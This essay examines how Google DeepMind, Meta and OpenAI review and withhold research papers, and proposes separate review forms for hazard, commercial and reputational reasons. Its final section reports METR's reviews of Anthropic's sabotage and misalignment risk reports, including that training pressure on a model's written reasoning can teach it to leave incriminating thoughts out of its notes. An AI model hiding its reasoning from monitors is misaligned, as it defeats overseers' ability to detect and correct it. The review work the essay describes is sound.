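The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. According to The Next Web, the newspaper cited seven current and former scientists at the lab, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before release. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that authors also often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing.

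The lab already had a review process, so the reported change was mainly that more people could block a paper. Each additional veto makes the lab more likely to stop a harmless one.

The embargo delays a paper labelled strategic for six months without anyone having to refuse it, so whoever applies the label makes the important decision. Outsiders don't know who that is or what "strategic" covers. The delay can also last much longer than six months. For example, an author who finishes a paper in April for an annual conference with a May deadline could not release it until October and would have to wait until the following May to submit it there. If another lab published the result before then, the author would lose the credit, although the company would still have had its head start.

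Three former scientists told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* went further, describing a ban on papers that reveal Gemini's secrets. One current researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* points out that OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

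The most contested claim came from one current employee, who told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than competing models, and another that revealed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeated both claims. The employee said the lab feared that the ChatGPT paper would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to the lab disputed this, saying that it does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw.

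This is one unnamed person's word against another's, and both could be describing the same events. A lab can have a sound general policy on vulnerabilities and still refuse one paper. Or the lab might have held the paper while OpenAI fixed the flaws, and the employee might have mistaken the delay for a refusal. It would help to know whether anyone reported the flaws to OpenAI and whether the paper was ever published.

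If the employee is right, the two refusals are more worrying together than separately, because a reviewer who stops papers that embarrass either Google or its main competitor will stop most honest comparisons of how safe their products are. As far as the descriptions show, neither paper would have revealed a trade secret.

Google DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). A person close to the lab told the Financial Times that researchers had become frustrated at spending time on work that the lab would never approve for strategic reasons, and that the changes were meant to help them. That is a good reason to refuse work early, but it doesn't explain why a finished paper should wait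 six months.

Some staff may have left Google DeepMind because of its stricter rules. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers through public information, found that in the second quarter of 2023 the lab was hiring about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only about two. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

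That is weak evidence that the rules caused the departures. Nolan also asked three current and two former employees about them, and they mentioned cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 35% went to Meta or OpenAI, which had reportedly tightened their own control over research, so those people probably weren't looking mainly for freedom to publish. The 25% who went to Anthropic might have been, but Anthropic could also offer them shares ahead of its flotation.

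The top of the approval chain has changed since the Financial Times report, when Demis Hassabis ran the lab. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run it since August 2026. That same month, news broke that Google was moving a responsibility team into global affairs. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle was shifting power from the lab back to Google's headquarters. It is unclear whether the embargo is still in force.

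### Meta puts its research lab through an extra review

FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, used to give away much of its best work, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, co-founded the lab in 2013 and was its chief scientist.

In autumn 2025 Kalley Huang and Cory Weinberg of The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that FAIR's research would have to go through an additional review before publication. Six people said some members of FAIR saw it as a new restriction on their freedom to share research outside Meta. Two said it had bothered LeCun so much that he mused to colleagues in September about quitting as chief scientist.

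The number of people credited with the news changed when other outlets retold the story. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributed the news of the stricter review to all six people, which makes the rule look better sourced than it was. It also reported a second reason for LeCun's unhappiness, Meta's appointment of Shengjia Zhao, who came from OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs.

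Huang and Weinberg linked the new rule to Meta's push for FAIR to contribute to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. They cited no source for this explanation.

According to heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that research was a main pillar of the superintelligence labs and that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. heise online presented this as a denial, but in the words it quoted, the spokesperson did not deny that the extra review existed. The reply is also compatible with everything the unnamed sources said, because a review can delay or change papers without stopping any of them.

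It's unclear who carries out the extra review. Under Meta's 2025 reorganisation, FAIR would report to Alexandr Wang, who previously ran the data company Scale AI. So would the AI product, data centre and infrastructure teams, according to Tom's Hardware. A FAIR scientist whose paper might help a competitor would therefore work, indirectly, for the executive who also oversees Meta's AI products.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company. The tensions The Decoder listed included the tighter control of publications, his view that large language models are a dead end, his trouble getting money for fundamental research and his waning influence. Any of these might have been enough to make him leave, so his departure doesn't prove that the review drove him out. His objection to the tighter control carries weight because he knew the lab so well, but the public learned of it from two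 unnamed colleagues.

Before the new rule, several former employees had already told Fortune (2025) that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta prioritized commercial teams. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division.

Dawn Song became Meta's vice-president of AI research in June 2026 and described the next frontier as "economically valuable" AI agents, according to Hale (2026) in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. By September Meta had launched a new family of open source models, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. But a company can release a model and withhold the paper that explains how it made the model, so the launch is weak evidence of how FAIR's authors fare in review.

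It is unclear whether the new rule caused FAIR to publish less in 2026. Counting its papers wouldn't settle this, because a division that has lost about 600 people would probably publish less under any rule. Meta could get better evidence from its own records by comparing how long papers waited for approval, and how many their authors withdrew, before and after the change.

### OpenAI moves its economists under global affairs

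The dispute at OpenAI concerns research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. The important change in who decides began in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left the company. OpenAI disbanded the team, and the members who studied economics moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024).

Brundage had also faced limits on what he could publish. He wrote in a blog post, later recalled in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, that OpenAI's outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him. He accepted that some limits are reasonable in industry and said he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policies, but for him the limits had become too much. His is probably the best testimony from any of the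 three companies, because he put his name to it and knew the rules from both writing papers and drafting the policies.

In 2023 it emerged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Fortune brought up the episode when Brundage left. Toner was a director and did not need a manager's approval for her paper, so a junior economist would have seen that publishing criticism was riskier for someone without her position.

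Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two of its economic researchers had left as a result. According to the news digest Ben's Bites, the report had four sources, all close to the situation. One of the researchers who left, data scientist Tom Cunningham, joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In an internal message when he left, he warned that the team was in effect becoming OpenAI's advocacy arm.

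Wired also reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who had worked for President Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase and has a reputation for expertise in damage control. This reporting line is the most useful fact in the story because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a colleague's motives. A team that studies whether AI will put people out of work reports to the executive who has to reassure governments about that risk. Even if Lehane never refused a paper, his economists would know what sort of result he would like.

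Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in a memo to staff after Cunningham left. According to Wired, he wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he also wrote that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it was putting AI into the world, and that people would therefore expect it to take responsibility for the outcome and help build solutions. A company spokesperson told the magazine that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits.

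In an essay for the New York Times at the end of April 2026, Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, reported that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. The subjects included:

- the environmental impact of AI;
- the gender gap and the urban-rural divide in who uses ChatGPT;
- how ChatGPT guides its users' decisions about their careers;
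- long-run economic forecasts.

Sun attributed this to "multiple sources" without giving a number. She explained in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that she interviewed more than 50 people for the essay, but they also included policymakers and staff at other companies, so the figure is little guide to how many confirmed this passage.

If a manager deprioritises a study and moves people to other work before they have results, there is no draft to submit and no refusal to record. The lab could then truthfully report that it had approved every economics paper its staff submitted. Deprioritising studies is also a normal part of a manager's job, since no team can study everything, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a project was dropped because it was dull or because it was awkward for the lab. Sun's list is suspicious because its topics have little in common apart from the risk of bad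 news.

One employee who had worked with Lehane told Sun that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would answer that the company would not release something about a problem until it had a solution. Lehane, however, told Sun that he wanted the economists on his team to "inform smart public-policy making" and not to do "niche" academic research.

Lehane's answer reasonably describes what a policy team is for, but it doesn't fit the list very well. How ChatGPT affects people's choice of career is hardly a niche question, and a legislator might find it more practical than most academic economics. In the remarks Sun quoted, Lehane did not address the claim that he held papers back until there was a solution.

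The employee's version resembles Kwon's memo, which makes it more plausible, although Kwon wrote about what OpenAI should do, not about holding papers back. The idea also resembles vulnerability disclosure, but without the deadline or the private warning to whoever can fix the problem. If AI is destroying jobs in a town, the people who could respond, such as legislators, employers and colleges, would need the paper to start. A rule that postpones publication until a solution exists could therefore postpone it forever, unless the lab gives those people the findings privately or adds a deadline.

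Sun found researchers at Anthropic less afraid to publish bad news. In January 2026, the company released a paper showing that a small but growing share of users hand their most personal decisions to its Claude models and often regret it. In another experiment, its researchers found that junior engineers who relied on AI coding agents understood their work less well. These examples show that a company selling AI can publish such results before it has solved the problem, though they don't prove that Anthropic publishes everything.

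OpenAI has also published unflattering results, which suggests that its review does not block everything embarrassing. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) highlighted a finding from OpenAI's latest economic research that companies' use of AI did not correlate with their revenue per employee. Three of the five authors worked for OpenAI, and the other two were academics it had paid to help.

In June the company had also announced an Economic Research Exchange, through which selected outside researchers would study AI's economic effects in "structured, project-based" work (OpenAI, 2026). By August it had named a first group. The programme could weaken Lehane's control over the subject if the researchers may publish without OpenAI's approval. Otherwise, the same people who chose the researchers could still decide which results are published.

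A later dispute at OpenAI was about handling information, not approving a paper, but it may affect how freely authors argue with reviewers. In early October 2026 the company fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whichever side is right, researchers now have a reason to hesitate before showing a disputed draft to someone outside the company.

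### Old and new deciders

The stated reasons in the table come from company spokespeople or named executives, except where marked. The reported reasons come mainly from unnamed staff. "Unnamed" in the table means the accounts of the change don't identify who approves papers.

| Company | Old decider | New decider | Stated reason | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed reviewers, in a process that staff found less bureaucratic | Several unnamed staff members, plus whoever labels a paper "strategic" | To preserve teams' ability to publish; to spare researchers work that would not win approval (one unnamed person close to the lab) | To protect Google's lead and Gemini's image (three former scientists, among seven current and former ones) |
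| Meta (FAIR) | Unnamed, but researchers had more freedom to share their work (six people) | Unnamed extra reviewers (two people), in a lab under Alexandr Wang | None for the extra review; Meta said it had not prevented anyone from publishing | To get more product work from FAIR and give competitors less help (The Information, without a named or counted source) |
| OpenAI (economic research) | Unnamed reviewers; Miles Brundage led the team until October 2024 | Unnamed for individual papers; Ronnie Chatterji leads the team and reports to Chris Lehane | To inform public policy (Lehane) and help build solutions (Kwon) | To avoid unflattering findings (four sources for Wired, an unstated number for Sun) |

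## Separating safety reasons from commercial and reputational ones

Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI often suspected that the real reasons for the new controls differed from the ones their employers gave. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right. The people who made the decision may not be sure either, because a refusal to publish can have several reasons.

Safety reasons get mixed with commercial and reputational ones partly because one reviewer often has several jobs. Blueprint for Free Speech reported that Google moved its responsibility team into global affairs. The move put people who test models for dangers in the same division as the company's lobbyists. If someone in that position objects to a paper about a flaw in Gemini, they may not know themselves whether they are objecting for safety reasons or to protect the company's interests.

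A safety reason is also easier to defend than a commercial or reputational one. Authors can dispute how much a paper would help a rival, but few want to argue that a conference talk is worth a small chance of catastrophe. A company sounds responsible when it publicly cites safety, but would sound guilty if it cited embarrassment. Reviewers therefore have an incentive to cite safety even when they mostly care about something else.

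Some findings are both hazardous and commercially valuable. Rivals and criminals would both like a cheap way to train a model that finds software flaws, so a lab may have legitimate commercial and safety reasons to withhold it. If a rival then publishes a similar method, the commercial reason lapses, and a lab that never recorded the hazard separately may release the rest of the work simply because it has no commercial advantage left to protect.

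### Two reasons for one omission

The best-known example of mixed reasons is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, how the dataset was built and the training method. It didn't specify which reason applied to which omission.

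The commercial and safety reasons probably don't apply equally to each omission. Rivals could use the amount of computing to estimate roughly what GPT-4 cost to train, but a criminal without a data centre could do little with the number. The training method might matter more for safety, since it could help others build similar models without OpenAI's safeguards. A reader who wanted to challenge one omission wouldn't know which reason to argue against.

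The same report shows how precisely OpenAI could withhold a single fact. It explains that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on one measure from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The graph gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the trend without learning the total.

OpenAI also planned to show further details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh "the competitive and safety considerations" against the scientific value of openness. Asking outsiders was a good idea, but this question groups competition with safety, so the advisers could recommend secrecy without saying whether safety alone would justify it. The passage doesn't name the advisers or set a date for reconsidering.

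### The case for commercial secrets, and the cost of mislabelling them

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping commercial secrets. A lab pays for its failed experiments as well as its successful ones, and a rival who reads the paper gets the successful results free. If a lab could never keep a lead, its owners would have less reason to pay for risky research, and might respond by banning publication. Researchers also know when they join that they are working for a business. From this point of view, even Google DeepMind's six-month embargo could be acceptable if the alternative is not publishing at all.

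A company might argue that keeping a method from its rivals makes everyone safer by slowing a dangerous race. This could be true in some cases, but the same argument could justify withholding any trade secret. A lab should accept it as a safety reason only if someone can describe the harm that publishing the particular paper would cause.

None of these arguments justifies calling a commercial secret a safety precaution, and a company that does so makes its real warnings less believable. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats the industry's talk of danger as a tactic. It points out that nuclear companies always played down their reactors' risks, and that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 did not observe one themselves. This is evidence about motives, and a company can profit from a warning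 that is true. But people who already suspect the motive will read a statement like the one in the GPT-4 report as confirmation.

Outsiders can learn much more when a lab gives separate reasons for withholding work, even if some of those reasons are wrong. Suppose a lab withholds 40 papers or passages in a year, 8 because they are hazardous, 24 to protect its lead and 8 because they are embarrassing. If it cites "safety and competition" every time, an outsider should put the chance that any one of them is hazardous at 20%. If it instead cites a hazard for those 8, and its reviewers also pass off 4 of the other 32 as hazards, the chance is 67% (8 in 12) for each item withheld as a hazard.

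The distinction between safety and commercial reasons matters most to another lab that has found the same method. If the second lab thinks the first is withholding its paper only to protect its lead, it has little reason to hold back its own.

### Legal and reputational reasons at Meta and DeepMind

A company can suppress a paper about safety for reasons unrelated to safety. On 8 September 2025, six current and former Meta employees publicly made allegations about the company's research on children who use its virtual reality products. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported their claim that, after Congress began scrutinising Meta in 2021, the company used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies. They said the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young users.

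According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta whistleblowers claim company buried information on child safety* (2025), the findings that Meta reportedly suppressed included one that somebody had sexually propositioned a child under 10 in a Meta app. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, accused the company of making teams "straight-up erase data that they don’t like". He and Cayce Savage testified the next day at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) hearing, and Roll Call (2025) covered their testimony.

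The most detailed public account of the procedure is a letter that ten senators from both parties sent to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 16 September (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). Citing the whistleblowers' documents, the senators wrote that a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking. They alleged that lawyers bypassed normal review, used attorney-client privilege to conceal research and ordered staff to destroy data. They also wrote that researchers could not ask teenagers survey questions that might lead to talk about dieting or body image.

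When researchers asked why, the legal staff reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and reputational risk, including the company's wish to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. American privacy law gives companies extra duties when they know that a user is under 13. If the account is right, Meta's lawyers were fairly frank about their reasons inside the company. A reputational form would have recorded those reasons accurately and made them look terrible, which might have led someone more senior to overrule the lawyers.

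Meta denied the allegations. A spokesperson said that the critics had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division, including studies of young people's safety. That figure suggests Meta did not stop all such work, but it is little help in judging the narrower claim that lawyers changed studies and limited their questions, because an approved study can still leave out an important question. The senators asked Meta for every application concerning minors under the protocol, with the reasons for any rejection or change and the names of the people who decided, and these records would do more to settle the dispute than either side's examples.

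DeepMind's reputational worries concerned a different subject, the risk that AI could cause human extinction. In 2026, The Decoder reported that a former DeepMind press officer had described a past ban on discussing it. This is one person's account, but an incident from 2022 is consistent with it. Marcus Hutter, a DeepMind researcher who also held a university post, co-wrote a paper arguing that a conflict between people and an advanced AI could be "fatal" for humanity. After a headline linked the paper to DeepMind, the company asked the publication to remove its name, Vice reported. DeepMind said that the paper had listed the company as Hutter's employer by mistake and that he had worked on the paper only in his university role.

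That may be true, since researchers with two employers sometimes list the wrong one. But DeepMind raised the matter after the headline appeared, which suggests that the publicity prompted the request. Objecting on safety grounds would have made no sense, because the argument gave nobody the means to cause harm. In 2023 Lila Ibrahim, then the lab's chief operating officer, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Fortune, 2026). By then, the company's senior executives could openly discuss a subject that had made it uncomfortable a year earlier.

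Restrictions meant to protect a company's reputation can outlast their purpose by decades. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported that employees were protesting against contract clauses that restricted their criticism of the company for life. Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers wanted Google to change the old contracts too.

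### What American classification rules forbid

The US government has a written rule against using one kind of secrecy for another purpose. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs how officials classify national security information. It forbids them to classify anything, or keep it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
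- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- prevent or delay the release of information that national security doesn't require them to protect.

To support this ban, the order requires officials to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and forbids them to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. The document must show who classified it, which of eight permitted categories applies, which portions are secret and when the secrecy ends, which can be a date or an event. If the official can't choose an earlier end, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25. If only a small part of a document is secret, officials should put it in a separate addendum whenever feasible, so that others can read the rest.

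These rules have not prevented excessive secrecy. Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) that overclassification was still rampant and most classification decisions were subjective. The CIA may insist on keeping a document secret even after the State Department approves its release. The last government-wide count, for 2017, recorded 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which somebody carried an earlier classification over into a new document. The government stopped reporting totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

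Harper's evidence covers overclassification of every kind, so it doesn't show how often officials were trying to hide embarrassment. The ban on classifying documents for that purpose would be hard to enforce, because a document rarely proves why an official classified it. An official who wants to hide a blunder can cite foreign relations, a permitted category, and the blunder may really have damaged them.

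Still, the rule gives people grounds to challenge a decision. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies can withhold records as classified only if the records are "in fact properly classified" under the order, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, so requesters can challenge the classification in court. Government staff who hold the information can also challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, and the order requires agencies to protect them from retribution. But this procedure excludes writings that staff must submit for prepublication review, which are the closest government equivalent to a lab author's paper.

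The order's ban concerns classification, so officials may also look for kinds of secrecy it doesn't cover. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* described a 2026 proposal to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a power the ban would not by itself restrict.

### One form for each ground

A lab could adapt the useful parts of the order to its own reasons for withholding material. Unlike a government agency, a company may legitimately keep secrets to compete, but it should say when that is the reason. In the design proposed here, anyone who wants to hold back part of a paper fills in a separate form for each reason.

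| Ground | What the form must state | Decider | Usual remedy | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Who could use which passage to do what harm, and why they couldn't do it already | The hazard panel of three | Remove the passage, or show it only to vetted people | An event, such as the repair of a flaw, with a review every year |
| Commercial | Which secret the paper reveals, and how long the company's lead would otherwise last | The head of research | Embargo | A fixed date, or earlier if someone else publishes the secret |
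| Reputational, where publication would break a law or contract | The law or clause, and the passage that would break it | The general counsel | Change or remove the passage | When the legal obstacle ends |
| Other reputational | Which statement is false or unfair, or what the company needs to prepare for | The research lead | Correct mistakes and warn the communications team | Ten working days |

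The reasons on each form must justify its remedy without relying on the other forms. The hazard panel shouldn't see the commercial form, and nobody should be the decider for two grounds on the same paper. The author receives every form, with the decider's name and written reasons. If the panel's reasons depend on something it can't tell the author, it should at least write that down.

A reviewer can test a reason by changing one fact and checking whether the reason still holds. If they see a hazard in the paper, would they still see it if another lab had written the paper and asked for advice? If the company wants an embargo, would it still want one if its main rival already knew the secret? If a reviewer objects to the tone of a chart, would they object to the same tone in a chart that made the company look good?

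The lab should reject a form if its reasons are copied from an earlier paper, since the American figures show how easily copying can become routine. It should also require a form when someone outside a research team stops a study or narrows its questions. Otherwise, managers can avoid the procedure by acting before there is a draft, as Meta's lawyers allegedly did and as may have happened to OpenAI's economists.

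Forms can't stop a dishonest reviewer from inventing a hazard, but reviewers have less reason to invent one if they can get a short commercial embargo openly. A lab that makes commercial objections shameful or very difficult to raise will probably receive more hazard forms with doubtful claims.

A more serious objection to judging each ground separately is that the lab can release a paper whose combined harms outweigh its benefits. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 6 on some scale, harm to safety of 3 and harm to the business of 4. Both deciders would release the paper because neither harm alone outweighs the benefits, even though the harms total 7. The lab can often avoid the problem by removing the hazardous passage, which leaves benefits of perhaps 5 and harm of 4. If it can't, the chief executive could withhold the paper for both reasons together, but should record that neither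 was sufficient alone and set a date for reconsidering. The company should not then tell the public that it withheld the paper for safety.

### One paper, two kinds of delay

Suppose a lab's researchers build an AI agent that finds flaws in the controllers that run factory pumps and valves. Their paper includes a new training method that made the agent cheap to build. An appendix lists the steps for attacking a widely used controller.

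If the recipe's commercial value halves every three months as rivals catch up, a quarter of it is left after six months and about 6% after a year. A six-month embargo would therefore protect most of that value. Cutting the recipe from the paper permanently would protect little more, and other scientists would never learn how the agent worked.

The danger from the appendix declines much more slowly. If factories replace 2% of the remaining vulnerable controllers each month, 89% are still in use after six months, and it takes about nine and a half years for the share to fall to 10%. An attacker would therefore have nearly as many targets after a six-month embargo as before it. Removing the steps protects the factories immediately, while readers still learn that an agent can find such flaws. The lab can still give the steps to the manufacturer. A short delay would also work if the manufacturer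 could repair every controller remotely within a month.

With separate forms, the authors can publish now without the recipe or the attack steps, or wait six months and publish everything except the steps. The hazard form stays in force after the embargo ends, until the manufacturer has dealt with, say, 90% of the controllers. Before either release, the panel should check that readers couldn't work out the missing steps from the results and the code. Executive Order 13526 addresses the same problem by letting officials classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal something secret.

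## Keeping reviewers independent of product and policy teams

Separate forms for hazards and trade secrets do little good if the same executive sets the bonuses of everyone who decides on them. A product team may want a paper published if it makes the product look good and withheld if it doesn't. Policy staff seldom gain anything from publication. A reviewer whose career depends on either group will find it hard to say no to that group.

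"Independent" is too vague for an auditor to check, but independence has at least six parts that leave evidence in contracts, organisation charts and minutes.

### What an auditor can look up

The auditor should use an organisation chart to trace the reviewers' reporting line up to the first manager they share with people who gain or lose from the paper. OpenAI's chief economist, for example, reports directly to the head of global affairs.

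A reviewer who reports to the legal department may still need good feedback from product managers to get promoted. Owning shares can also make a reviewer less independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A staff reviewer paid partly in shares wouldn't meet that standard, and would lose money if an unflattering paper lowered the share price.

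Reviewers are more independent if they can request any draft, dataset or interview than if they see only what others send them. Reviewers who cannot stop a paper are only advisers. Protection from removal has to cover the whole panel as well as its members, since a company can abolish an inconvenient panel without dismissing anyone. A recusal rule requires reviewers to step aside when a paper involves their own collaborators, products or money. A lab could copy the Common Rule's wording on conflicts of interest, and its minutes would show whether reviewers ever recused themselves.

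### Three review bodies that didn't last

In 2016 DeepMind's health division appointed a panel of outside reviewers chaired by Julian Huppert, a former British member of parliament. The division was building Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients with kidney injuries. The panel reviewed products and the handling of patient data, not research papers, but it had unusual freedom. Its members had careers elsewhere and could question staff, commission outside checks with DeepMind's money and publish what they found, though they could not stop anything the division did. In 2017 they criticised the company's original agreement with a London hospital trust as unclear, and in 2018 they warned about the market power the company might gain.

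In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google and that the panel would end, saying that a structure designed for a British company was unlikely to suit a global one. The panel's arrangements for pay and access had been good, but nothing protected it from a reorganisation. The reorganisation ended the panel's criticism, though there is no good evidence that DeepMind reorganised for that reason.

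Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and head of global affairs, announced an external advisory council on 26 March 2019, and it lasted nine days. Its eight members included a philosopher, an economist and several technical researchers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), the council would review projects and report on whether they broke Google's AI Principles. Walker said the reports "will help keep us honest". The council would have no set agenda and no veto.

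Critics immediately objected to two of the members. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google had recently faced staff protests over military drones. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics accused her of campaigning against LGBTQ rights. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James, another member declined to serve, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April before it had reviewed anything.

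The council had little power and its members had little protection from removal, but its collapse also shows a drawback of protecting reviewers. If Google had given the members fixed terms, the staff who objected to James would have had to accept her until her term ended. A lab that wants to make its reviewers hard to remove should consult its staff before appointing them.

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked the company's projects against its AI Principles. BTW Media reported that the team had about 30 people and did more than 500 reviews in a year. It belonged to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division, so Google had AI reviewers in the same division as its lobbyists well before the September 2026 move.

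In early 2024 the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, as did Sara Tangdall, its lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles. Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and about three people stayed. A spokesperson said the change would strengthen the work and extend it across the company, but declined to explain how Google would manage it in future. Outsiders can't judge the team's independence from its 500 reviews without knowing how many projects it stopped or changed.

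### What METR added from outside

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It reads the full text and then tells the public whether the parts left out of the published version matter. This arrangement would also suit research papers.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions on four criteria:

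- their general nature and scope;
- whether the public reasons for them were sound;
- whether they balanced the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency;
- whether anything removed affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the cuts were small, accurately marked and justified on balance. They removed details that competitors could plausibly have used, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR did ask Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence that its new models had not made a dramatic leap in ability, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

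METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had said in a questionnaire that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its notes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic released METR's review together with one by its own staff, so readers could compare the two (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

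In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion both times, and a reviewer who wanted to please the company could have left out the criticisms.

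In the autumn, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's argument about models that pursue the wrong goals, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld material mattered more this time, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

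The public and private versions of the August report also differed in how precisely they described AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public phrase was defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly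 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outside reviewer can also end up vouching for evidence that nobody else may see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. This work led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. But METR could disclose that the redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

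In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict, because otherwise readers can't tell a competent reviewer from an overly friendly one. Cotra had worked on an earlier METR investigation and accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. But a report that has lost most of its best evidence falls far short of that ideal, even if every redaction protects a real trade secret.

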